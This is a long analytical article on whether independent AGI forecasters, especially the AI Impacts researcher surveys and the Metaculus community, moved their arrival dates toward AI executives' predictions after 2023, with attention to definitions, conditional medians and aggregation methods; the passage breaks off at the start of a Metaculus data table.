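# Which forecasters changed their AGI dates after 2023, and did they move toward the AI executives?

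## Who forecasts AGI, and how a forecast can be said to move

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Researchers have published dates for its arrival for decades without agreeing on the test a system would have to pass. In 2022 most independent forecasters expected it decades later than the heads of the AI companies did, and much of that gap has since closed. This may mean that the independent forecasters came to agree with the executives, but that conclusion rests on comparing forecasts that different people made, by different methods, about different events. Some of the forecast dates can also change without anyone reconsidering their view.

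### Six groups of forecasters

The largest surveys cover published AI researchers. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the research organisation AI Impacts polled people who had published at leading AI venues and merged their answers into a single estimate. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2024) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. These researchers know the technology but have no special training in forecasting, and they gain little by naming one year rather than another.

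Metaculus is a website where anyone who signs up can enter probabilities on precisely worded questions and earn scores once the answers are known. Its headline number, the "community prediction", is the median of users' forecasts, weighted toward recent ones. The scoring rewards honesty, though users may wait decades for a score on a question about AGI. Benjamin Todd suspects in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review for the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, that the AGI questions draw people who are unusually keen on AI.

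Superforecasters are people selected for their record of accurate forecasts, mostly on political and economic events a year or two away. Nobody knows how well that skill carries over to something as unprecedented as AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys them monthly, alongside AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry leaders, in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP).

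Timeline modellers specify a mechanism for reaching AGI and calculate a date from it. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "Biological Anchors" model, for example, estimated when AI developers could afford as much computation as a human brain might require. Readers can inspect the assumptions, but Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that modest changes to the biological inputs can move the answer by decades. A modeller with a well-known scenario also has a reputational stake in it.

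Executives of AI companies give their dates in essays, interviews and submissions to governments, usually without explaining how they reached them. They see the next generation of systems before anyone else, but they also have investors to persuade and staff to recruit. Sarma and colleagues also point out a circularity, in that the firms giving the earliest dates are often the ones spending the most on the basis of those dates.

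Reports from governments and intergovernmental bodies rely heavily on other people's forecasts. The best-known is the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition the British government published in February 2026. Officials want a date so they can plan, which gives them less reason than a company to prefer an early one. However, a new date in an official report may come from an older forecast published elsewhere.

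These groups overlap. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario and one of the most cited independent modellers, worked at OpenAI until 2024. 80,000 Hours names Eli Lifland, who worked on the forecasts behind the same scenario, as a leader of Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters with a strong interest in AI. LEAP counts industry leaders among its experts. Sarma and colleagues, who wrote their review at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, thank both Cotra and Kokotajlo for comments. "Independent" can therefore mean only that a forecaster does not now run an AI company. When two groups agree, it is worth checking whether they share members.

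### What each date is a date for

The forecasts are also for different events. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (Anthony, 2020), originally titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?*, sets the easiest test in common use. It requires one unified program to do four things that are easy for a typical college-educated person. The AI Impacts surveys set the hardest tests, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). AGI as defined in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) falls between these in difficulty, as does "powerful AI", the term that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, prefers.

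| Event | What has to happen | Where the wording comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | One system passes a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, scores at least 90% on a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, reaches the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section, and explores all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Metaculus |
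| Powerful AI | Models perform at the level of a Nobel laureate across multiple fields | Amodei, as Sarma and colleagues report him |
| AGI | A commercially available system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Forecasting Research Institute |
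| HLMI | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Grace and colleagues |
| FAOL | Every occupation could be fully automated | Grace and colleagues |

The order is rough because a Nobel laureate is more capable than a 90th-percentile professional, but "multiple fields" covers much less than every desk occupation in the economy. Todd marks the definition behind the company leaders' dates as unclear.

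The last two rows of the table are even odder, because respondents to the 2023 survey put FAOL 69 years after HLMI. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation, and FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. Todd suggests that respondents may imagine people keeping a few jobs that machines could technically do, such as the priesthood, or that they may not have thought hard about the questions. Sarma and colleagues suggest that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability. That would explain the late date, but it doesn't fit the survey's wording, which concerns what could be automated. The table lists FAOL last because respondents date it last, but the 69-year gap is a reason not to read much precision into any of these dates.

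Metaculus has a second, harder question that does not fit on the ladder. Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised, Tested, and Publicly Announced?* reproduces its criteria, which include a two-hour adversarial Turing test, an average of at least 90% on a broad set of knowledge questions, and the assembly of a 1:8 scale model Ferrari by a robot. Todd thinks these criteria are too strict, because robotics lags behind, but also too lax, because a system could meet them and still be unable to do most remote jobs or produce a scientific insight. At the end of October 2025, the community's median for this question was more than five years later than its median for the weak one. The two questions describe different systems, so this gap does not require any disagreement about the pace of AI.

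Some dates refer to a different stage. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when ordinary products use it and when it measurably affects the economy. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

Even careful writers switch between definitions, and each switch changes what the accompanying year refers to. In their summary, Sarma and colleagues take HLMI to mean machines that outperform people at every task. Later they attach the 2023 result to an older and much weaker wording, about carrying out "most human professions" as well as a typical human. (Language models drafted most of their text, which the researchers then checked.) Todd paraphrases HLMI as doing every task "better or more cheaply", but the survey requires both. The Forecasting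 Research Institute gives the definition in the table, but a footnote to the same article describes AGI as a system that beats *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.

### Median dates and conditional forecasts

Most of the years in these debates are medians, meaning the year by which a forecaster gives a 50% chance that the event has happened. A median of 2040 therefore leaves a 50% chance that it happens later or never. Executives are often less precise. Amodei's remark that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" gives the early end of a range, so comparing it with someone else's median would overstate their disagreement. Todd handles this by comparing the years by which each of his groups gives a 25% chance, which is sound as long as nobody reads those years as medians.

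A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition is met. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AGI was before 2100, and in what year it would arrive if it did come by then. The median expert put the probability of AGI before 2100 at 80%. Assuming it does arrive by then, experts gave a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

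The year 2050 is therefore not the panel's plain median date. Write F(t) for the chance that AGI has arrived by year t, given that it arrives before 2100. The plain chance is then

P(t) = 0.8 × F(t)

At 2050, the conditional probability F is 0.5 and the unconditional probability P is 0.4. For P to reach 0.5, F has to reach 0.625, which is halfway between the panel's values for 2050 and 2065. Linear interpolation therefore puts the unconditional median at about 2057 or 2058. This is an approximation, because the inputs are medians across many people rather than one person's consistent beliefs, but it shows that quoting the 2050 median without its condition makes the experts' forecast look about seven years earlier than it is.

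The panel was forecasting opinion, since the question was whether more than half of its own members would agree that AGI exists. An earlier LEAP report had presented a forecast of what panelists would say as a plain probability, and critics objected. According to a commenter under *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, the institute then corrected the wording.

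The AI Impacts forecasts are conditional too, because they assume that science continues without disruption. Grace and colleagues give no probability for that condition in their headline result, so readers cannot make the same conversion.

### Remaining time

Whether a forecast has moved depends on whether we compare median dates or the remaining time, meaning the median date minus the date of the forecast. If a forecaster says in 2023 that AGI is five years away and says the same in 2026, her median date has moved three years later, from 2028 to 2031, but the remaining time has not changed.

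The two measures are tied together:

change in remaining time = change in median date − time elapsed

To keep her date at 2028, the forecaster would have had to say "two years" in 2026. Neither a fixed date nor a fixed number of years remaining is automatically the reasonable choice. Suppose that at the start of 2024 she thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next ten years, so her median is the start of 2029. If three years pass without AGI and she learns nothing else, her probability spreads evenly over the seven years left, and her median moves to the middle of 2030. Her date is now a year and a half later, although the remaining time has shrunk from five years to three and a half. A forecaster's date can therefore move modestly later simply because AGI has not arrived.

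A forecast that stays the same number of years away for decades is more suspicious. Sarma and colleagues describe a "moving horizon" in older predictions, in which people kept placing AGI roughly 15 to 25 years ahead. They add that this finding comes from a limited set of predictions. The pattern still suggests a useful check on claims that a group has changed its view. The group's date has moved earlier only if its remaining time has fallen by more than the time that passed between its forecasts.

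### Splitting a change in the gap

The gap is an independent group's median date minus an executive's stated date, for definitions as close as can be found. It follows that

change in gap = change in independent date − change in executive date

with a negative change meaning a move to an earlier year, or a narrower gap. Take an imaginary panel that said 2050 in 2023, when an executive said "five years away", meaning 2028. The gap was 22 years. In 2026 the panel still says 2050 and the executive still says "five years away". The gap is now 19 years, because 0 − 3 = −3. It has narrowed, and the outsiders have not budged.

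If the panel moves its date 15 years earlier, to 2035, while the executive repeats his forecast as before, which makes his date 3 years later, the gap falls to 4 years. That is a change of −15 − 3 = −18, and the panel accounts for 15 of the 18 years. If the executive had instead moved his date one year earlier, to 2027, the gap would be 8 years and the change −15 − (−1) = −14. The panel's 15-year move would then exceed the 14-year narrowing, because the executive's date also moved a year earlier.

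Subtracting one forecast date from another is a reliable comparison only when each side keeps its definition of AGI. If an executive keeps his date but quietly adopts an easier definition, he has changed his forecast, and the subtraction won't show it. It also doesn't show why two dates moved closer, which can happen because one group copied the other or because both looked at the same new systems.

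### Movement without a change of mind

A group's forecast can change even when none of its members change their minds, and the simplest reason is a change in who answers. Metaculus gives an example in its help pages. On the first day of a question, Alex forecasts 80% and Bailey 60%, so the community prediction is 70%. Cedar joins on the second day with 20%, which lowers it to 60%. Bailey withdraws after the third day, and it drops to 50%. A chart of the question would show a steady decline, although nobody revised a forecast. The AI Impacts surveys may have the same problem on a larger scale, since Grace and colleagues had 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023.

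Following the same individuals avoids this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave in the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026. In the second survey, both groups expected AI to matter more to society by 2040 than they had in the first, but the comparison did not cover the date of AGI.

Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing also shifts forecasts by ten to fifteen years within a single definition, about as much as the 13 years by which the HLMI median moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The answer format matters too. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a critique from the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a question on human extinction by 2100 that drew a median of 5% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered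 in odds and saw examples such as lightning strikes. Extinction is far harder to quantify than a software milestone, so the distortion in AGI dates is presumably smaller. Wording is a poor explanation for any shift between rounds of the researcher surveys, because almost all the questions were identical in 2016, 2022 and 2023, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

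The third possibility is a new statistical method. If three people give median dates of 2030, 2040 and 2100, the group median is 2040 and the group mean is about 2057, so an analyst who switches from the median to the mean moves the forecast about 17 years later without any new data. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) is a report on the many such choices that survey data allow. For years, Metaculus ran a second aggregate beside the community prediction, using a more elaborate model to weight and adjust each user's forecasts, and retired it in November 2024. On questions that resolved in 2021, the two aggregates were almost equally accurate, with error scores of 0.107 and 0.108. Similar accuracy on short-term questions does not guarantee similar dates for AGI, and a chart that joins the two series could show a jump where they meet.

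## Published AI researchers in the AI Impacts surveys

Published AI researchers' median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 2060 in the summer of 2022 to 2047 in the autumn of 2023, and to 2042 by the end of 2024. AI Impacts has asked researchers nearly the same questions since 2016, so its surveys are a good place to test whether a falling date reflects a change of opinion. This needs testing because the largest fall came in the 2023 survey, which had nearly four times as many respondents as the previous one and recruited from four new venues. Respondents also did not see the calculation that produces the headline year.

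### Four rounds in eight years

| Round | When researchers answered | Respondents | HLMI median | Years away | FAOL median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 5 to 24 October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The first three rows follow the October 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. AI Impacts originally reported the 2022 result for HLMI as 2059. A footnote in the January 2024 preprint explains that small changes to the code and data cleaning later moved it to 2060. Both years are still cited.

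In 2022 AI Impacts invited authors from two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR. AI Impacts collected the names of everyone who had published at these six venues in 2022 and found email addresses for 92% of them, 20,066 in all. It first ran a pilot with two groups of 1,003 people and offered payment to only one group. After comparing the response rates, it offered every participant $50. About 1,600 addresses failed. Of the remaining 18,459 researchers, 15% answered at least one question.

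For the 2024 round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. It published the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* in September 2026, about 21 months after the researchers had answered. The two medians in the last row of the table come from an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), so they deserve slightly less confidence than the earlier rows, which come from the survey team's own paper.

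The HLMI date moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in about fourteen months, and another five years earlier in the fourteen months after that. The FAOL date moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in 2023, so more than half of the 2023 shift reversed the earlier one.

### From individual answers to a single year

AI Impacts asks about dates in two formats and randomly assigns each participant to one. In the "fixed-probabilities" format, researchers estimate how many years it will take until HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. In the "fixed-years" format, they estimate the chance that it will have arrived within 10, 20 and 40 years. In both formats, each researcher gives three points that pair a year with a probability.

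The analysts then draw a curve through or near those points. They use the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero on the day of the survey and climb toward 100%, with one parameter for the shape of the climb and another for its scale. For each respondent they choose the two parameters that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible:

Σ [pⱼ − F(tⱼ)]²

Here pⱼ is the probability the respondent gave for year tⱼ, and F(tⱼ) is the height of the curve in that year. With only two parameters, the curve usually cannot pass through all three points. Adamczewski found that when the fit is bad, the curve tends to match two of the points and miss the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance of an event within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Every gamma curve also eventually approaches 100%, so it cannot properly represent a respondent who thinks HLMI may never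 come.

In the next step, the analysts average the heights of all N curves in each year:

F̄(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N

The published median date is the year in which this average curve reaches 50%. That year can differ from the date given by the respondent in the middle of the group. Suppose five researchers give the following chances that HLMI will have arrived:

| | Ada | Bruno | Chen | Dana | Emil | Average |
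|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2040 | 85% | 70% | 20% | 5% | 0% | 36% |
| By 2050 | 95% | 90% | 40% | 15% | 10% | 50% |
| By 2060 | 99% | 96% | 55% | 30% | 15% | 59% |

The average reaches 50% in 2050, so AI Impacts would report 2050. Chen, whose HLMI forecast is the middle of the five, doesn't reach 50% until about 2057. The average gets there sooner because Ada and Bruno are nearly certain. If they both became less confident, the published date would move later even if Chen's view stayed the same.

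The real data show the same pattern on a smaller scale. In the fixed-probabilities half of the 2023 sample, the average curve reaches 50% after 17 years, but the median answer in Adamczewski's tables is 20 years. In the fixed-years half, the average curve reaches 50% after 34 years, but the median respondent gave a 50% chance within 40 years. The typical researcher's forecast was thus three to six years later than the published figure for the same question format.

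Averaging the years would be worse than averaging the probabilities. When researchers estimated how many years it would take for full automation of labor (FAOL) to become 50% likely, the median answer was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years because a few people entered enormous numbers. Averaging probabilities limits the effect of extreme answers, because every answer must be between 0% and 100%.

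The 17-year difference between the two formats is a more serious problem, and is larger than the 13-year fall that made the 2023 survey famous. The fixed-years format has produced later dates in every round. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. An average of two such different dates is a poor guide to exactly when researchers expect HLMI, but it is still useful for measuring change if each round combines the formats in the same way.

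### Was the 13-year fall a change of opinion?

The difference between the 2022 and 2023 answers is unlikely to be due to chance. Grace and colleagues compared answers in the fixed-probabilities format using Yuen's test, which compares averages after trimming the most extreme values to limit the effect of outliers. The p-value was 0.0001 for HLMI and 0.0052 for FAOL. If the two groups of researchers had held the same views, a difference at least this large would appear in about 1 in 10,000 surveys for HLMI and 1 in 200 for FAOL.

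Grace and colleagues checked whether the fall came from adding four venues (ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and JMLR), whose authors could have expected HLMI earlier all along. They report that respondents from these venues had similar opinions to those from the original two, NeurIPS and ICML. This is the closest thing to a like-for-like comparison between the two rounds, and it implies that a survey of only NeurIPS and ICML authors would also have found a large fall, though perhaps not one of exactly 13 years.

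A change in the nationality of the respondents could have had a similar effect, because researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. But a rise of 20 percentage points in the share of Asian-educated respondents would have moved the date by only roughly two years. Even a change from a sample with no Asian-educated researchers to one with only Asian-educated researchers would account for just 11 or so of the 13 years.

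AI Impacts also changed the order and flow of the questionnaire, which could have affected the answers, given how strongly these respondents react to format. But the definition of HLMI and the two answer formats stayed the same. Grace and colleagues also point out that even the more conservative half of the 2023 sample, which answered in fixed years, expected HLMI sooner than the whole 2022 sample had. This is weaker support than it sounds, because a 50% chance after 34 years means 2057, only three years before the 2022 date.

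Critics have focused on the people who did not reply. One commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a summary of the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that researchers who are unconcerned about AI risk probably ignored the invitation and would have answered differently. The 15% response rate makes that possible, but it is not unusual. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the rate predicted for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was only about 10%. They also found that most groups they could identify replied at similar rates. The main exception was senior researchers. AI Impacts reports that authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average invitee.

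Non-response bias is a stronger reason to doubt the forecast dates themselves than to doubt that they moved earlier. If researchers who forecast early dates are always more willing to respond, every round will be biased in the same direction, and the difference between rounds will be roughly right. Bias could explain the shift only if it grew sharply in the fourteen months between rounds. That is possible, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in that period and may have made enthusiasts keener to answer, but the surveys contain no sign of it.

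AI Impacts surveyed different researchers in 2023 than in 2022, so the surveys cannot show that any individual revised a forecast. It draws a new list each time from the previous year's authors. The change in respondents probably matters little over the fourteen months between those two surveys, but it matters a great deal over the seven years from 2016 to 2023. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area for only five years, and so had typically entered it after the 2016 survey, which makes the comparison with 2016 largely one between two generations of researchers.

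For FAOL, that longer comparison gives a similar result without fitting or averaging gamma curves. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first round, the median respondent put a 50% chance of FAOL 100 years away, in 2116. In 2023 the median answer to the same kind of question was 70 years, or 2093. The median date therefore moved 23 years earlier, close to the 20-year difference between the two averages.

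These checks make it very likely that the field's forecasts for HLMI moved substantially earlier between 2022 and 2023. The figure of 13 years is much less certain, and it describes only the year by which researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance. The year by which they gave it a 10% chance moved by two years, from 2029 to 2027. Researchers already took an early arrival seriously in 2022, and they mainly shortened how long they expected to wait if HLMI did not come early.

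The further fall to 2042 is harder to examine because the available figures are totals, without a breakdown by format or venue. AI Impacts invited authors from the same six venues in both years, which removes the largest complication of the previous comparison. A change of method also seems unlikely, although Adamczewski's report recommended different statistics and AI Impacts planned to use his code in later rounds. Portfolio lists the 2042 figure beside an unchanged 2047 for 2023, which suggests that AI Impacts calculated both in the old way.

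### Which milestones moved, and which came early

AI Impacts also asks when AI will be able to do each of 39 narrower tasks. A task counts as "feasible" once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year, whether or not the laboratory chooses to. Each participant estimates dates for only four tasks, so about 250 people answer for each one.

These forecasts moved much less than the HLMI date. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both 2022 and 2023, researchers moved 21 earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year earlier. Most of the tasks were already expected in less than ten years, so their dates had less room to fall than the HLMI date, which moved 13 years earlier. Because fourteen months had passed between the surveys, a date one year earlier meant that the expected remaining time had shrunk by more than two years.

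The largest revisions concerned work that people had thought of as creative or highly skilled. AI Impacts singled out two of them in a post reproduced by DailyAI. In 2023, researchers expected AI to be able to write a *New York Times* bestselling novel about nine years earlier than they had in 2022, and expected the job of AI researcher to become fully automatable about 25 years earlier. AI researcher is the only one of the survey's four occupations with an earlier date in 2023 than in 2016. The 2023 respondents gave later dates than the 2016 respondents for the other three (truck driver, retail salesperson and surgeon) and for 15 of the 18 narrower tasks that had been in the first survey.

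Writing short, simple Python programs from a specification and a few examples is the clearest case of a milestone that arrived early. In 2022 researchers gave AI a 50% chance of doing this by about 2027, and a year later they moved the date to 2025. Todd judges in his review that AI systems could perhaps already do it at the time of the 2023 survey, and definitely could by 2024. So the first forecast was at least three years too late, and the second was still late.

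One task cannot establish that researchers systematically underestimate AI. Even a well-calibrated group would see half of its milestones arrive before its median dates. A fair test would compare the forecast for every task on the list with the date the task became feasible, but many of those dates are disputable. AI Impacts kept every task from 2016 on the questionnaire, whether or not its own researchers thought AI could already do it, so some respondents gave future dates for tasks that others would have counted as done.

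Other forecasts from 2023 will allow more such checks. Researchers gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch, fine-tune a language model without help, and produce a song that listeners could not distinguish from a new one by a particular hit artist. They expected six tasks to take more than ten years:

| Task | Years until a 50% chance, as of 2023 |
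|---|---|
| Replicate a high-quality machine learning paper | 12 |
| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world after spending time in it | 12 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | 17 |
| Research and write a high-quality machine learning paper | 19 |
| Prove theorems that today's top mathematics journals would publish | 22 |
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 27 |

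Only one of the six involves physical work. In 2023, researchers expected AI to be able to wire a house before it could do original research in their own field.

### Why the date for all occupations is so much later

In every round, researchers have dated FAOL decades after HLMI, the inconsistency noted for 2023. The gap grew from 75 years in 2016 to 104 in 2022, then narrowed to 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. Portfolio reports that the researchers behind the survey still cannot fully explain it.

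AI Impacts put the HLMI question to some participants and the FAOL question to others, so few respondents had a chance to notice the contradiction. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question. The HLMI date of 2047 and the FAOL date of 2116 therefore come from separate samples of the same population, and shouldn't be read as the views of one typical researcher.

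The lead-up to the two questions also differed. Those who dated FAOL had first dated the automation of four occupations, and had then named an existing job that they expected to be among the last automated. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77), health care (56) and management (49). Someone who has just thought about which jobs are hardest to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs. Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues mention both differences as possible causes. They add that, in their experience of testing the questions, people may think of physical work when they hear "occupations" but not "tasks", or may have adoption in mind rather than feasibility.

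None of these explanations obviously accounts for a gap of 56 years or more. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi pointed out that the forecasts imply a strange future, in which AI does everything better than people, including AI research, but society leaves that ability partly unused for two generations. This supports Todd's suggestion that respondents may not have thought hard about the questions.

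AI Impacts also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. At that pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years researchers gave for HLMI and far from the 93 they gave for FAOL. The projection doesn't account for any acceleration, and reaching human level in one area is easier than reaching it in all of them. Still, it suggests that the HLMI answers fit better than the FAOL answers with what researchers say about their own work.

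The FAOL median is also a poor summary of what people believe. When Adamczewski plotted the individual curves for 2080 and 2100, he found two clusters, one with probabilities close to zero and the other with probabilities close to one. Averaging them produces a 50% date in the early twenty-second century, which few people in either cluster would choose. The average curve then rises slowly, reaching 80% only in 2843.

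Adamczewski responds to the puzzle by treating HLMI and FAOL as two descriptions of the same event and combining the answers. He also uses the median probability in each year instead of the average, and fits curves that pass exactly through each respondent's three points. This gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Combining the answers and using medians both change the result a good deal, while the exact curves make almost no difference. He has only "moderate" confidence that combining the answers is an improvement, and "very low" confidence that using medians is.

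One reader posted the result on the forum LessWrong under the title *experts ai timelines are longer than you have been told*. The title is partly right, because Adamczewski found that people quote the HLMI date far more often than the FAOL date, and anyone who hears only the HLMI date gets a one-sided picture. But 2073 is a compromise between two sets of answers, not a better measurement of the same thing, and it is right only if both sets are equally good evidence about one event. If the FAOL group was dating the adoption of AI, or was misled into a later answer by thinking about the hardest job, then 2073 is too late as well.

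The choice matters less for the question of who moved. Adamczewski reanalysed only the 2023 round, so his figures contain no trend. But the dates for HLMI and FAOL both moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, and again in 2024, so a combined date calculated the same way each time would almost certainly have moved earlier too. His more important contribution may be to show how little the researchers agree. When asked, in effect, about 2048, the middle half of them gave full automation anywhere from a 1% to a 60% chance. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, recommends his report in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, even though the report criticises the earlier presentation.

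### Company researchers and polls since 2024

The surveys sample people who publish at the six venues, where the companies building the most advanced systems have been publishing less. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the 2024 round think that staff at these companies are therefore probably under-represented. They also caution that the sample does not represent the AI industry as a whole.

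If the company researchers missing from the surveys expect AGI as early as their chief executives do, including them in proportion would make the median date earlier. The surveys would also understate the change since 2022, because the sample would have been losing some of the people with the earliest forecasts while the median date was getting earlier. But company researchers may well disagree with their employers, and the surveys don't give an estimate for them as a group. Their absence does help in a comparison with executives, because the surveys come closer to measuring an independent opinion than they would if a large share of respondents worked for those executives.

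The latest answers that AI Impacts has published are from December 2024. There is little newer evidence on published researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a small online poll of 103 of them by the news site Cybernews, held between 1 and 9 October 2026. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks for which nobody trained it. Of those polled, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Only 3.9% thought it impossible.

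Adding the first three groups gives 66%, so the middle respondent expected AGI by about 2031 at the latest. That is at least a decade before the 2042 date for HLMI, but the gap does not measure a shift between 2024 and 2026. The poll's test for AGI is much easier to pass than HLMI, which covers every task, including physical work. Cybernews also accepted people who had only contributed to preprints, whereas AI Impacts requires a publication at a leading venue. With 103 respondents, the margin of error on a result near 50% is about ten percentage points even if the sample is random, and volunteers in an online poll may not be a random sample.

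The same respondents were less sure how AGI would come about. Just over half (52.4%) said it requires a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% considered current methods sufficient, and 26.2% thought they might be. Two-thirds of the sample believed that AGI exists or will arrive within five years, so at least some of those who said it requires a breakthrough must expect one soon or think it has already happened.

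## The Metaculus community

Most of the shift toward early AGI dates among users of the forecasting website Metaculus happened in 2022 and early 2023. Over about a year, their median date for the harder of the site's two AGI questions moved some 26 years earlier, to October 2031. By October 2026 it had moved less than a year further, to November 2030. The date for the easier question is now later than it was in 2023. Users can revise their forecasts at any time, so Metaculus also records reversals that surveys held a year or more apart would miss.

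### The tests behind the two questions

The weak question opened in January 2020 and the general question that August. Each requires a single system to pass four tests.

| Ability | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes text, images and audio |
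| Language and knowledge | Score at least 90% on a test of ambiguous pronouns | Average at least 90% across a broad set of subject questions |
| Problem-solving | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section, working from images of the pages | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level coding problems in the APPS benchmark, with one answer per problem |
| Action | Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions |

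The Loebner Prize was a contest for chatbots that tried to pass as human. In an adversarial Turing test, the judges ask hard questions to expose the machine. The pronoun test uses sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the reader needs common sense to know that "it" is the trophy. A typical college graduate should find the weak tests easy, but the general tests only have to be possible for some people.

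The system must be integrated, not a bundle of specialised programs. It must be able, for example, to explain its answer to an exam problem or describe what it is doing while it builds the car.

Metaculus has loosened both sets of tests slightly. The original version of the weak question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data, a limit that outsiders could hardly have checked. The general question used to require a score of at least 75% in every subject, and a copy on the forecasting site Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, still does. By March 2026, Metaculus had dropped this minimum and kept only the required 90% average, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*. These changes are too small to explain a shift of decades, but early and late forecasters were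 not answering exactly the same question.

The general question can resolve in three ways: someone demonstrates a system that passes all four tests, developers credibly state that their system could pass them, or the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote that a system qualifies. The weak question has similar rules. In every case, the official answer is the day someone first described the system publicly, even if the judgement comes much later.

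### How Metaculus calculates the median

Users stake no money, and Metaculus leaves bots out of the community prediction by default. On a date question, each user combines up to five bell-shaped distributions into a curve showing how likely the event is at different times. Metaculus then combines the users' curves and reports the date by which the combined curve gives the event a 50% chance of having happened.

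The weighting toward recent forecasts is steep. Metaculus ranks the standing forecasts from oldest to newest, and gives the forecast in place n a weight of

w(n) ∝ e^√n

With 1,800 standing forecasts, about as many as the weak question has attracted, this formula gives half of the total weight to roughly the newest 57 and about nine-tenths to the newest 185. The headline date therefore responds quickly to news, but it mostly reflects the views of people who updated recently. A few dozen active users can move it substantially even if nobody else changes their forecast.

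Newcomers among these users also see the community's current median before they enter a date of their own, unless they choose to hide it. Metaculus hides the median when a question first opens, so that early forecasts do not anchor later ones, but both AGI questions have been open since 2020.

### The dates since 2020

The early figures below come from The Decoder's 2023 news article *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*; from Rose Hadshar, who wrote up a 2022 forecasting tournament with the Forecasting Research Institute; and from 80,000 Hours. Most of the later ones come from archived copies of two Metaculus pages, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). The "middle half" runs from the date by which the community gives a 25% chance that the system will have been devised to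 the date by which it gives a 75% chance.

**Weakly general AI**

| Date of forecast | Median date | Years away | Middle half | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | About 30 | | The Decoder |
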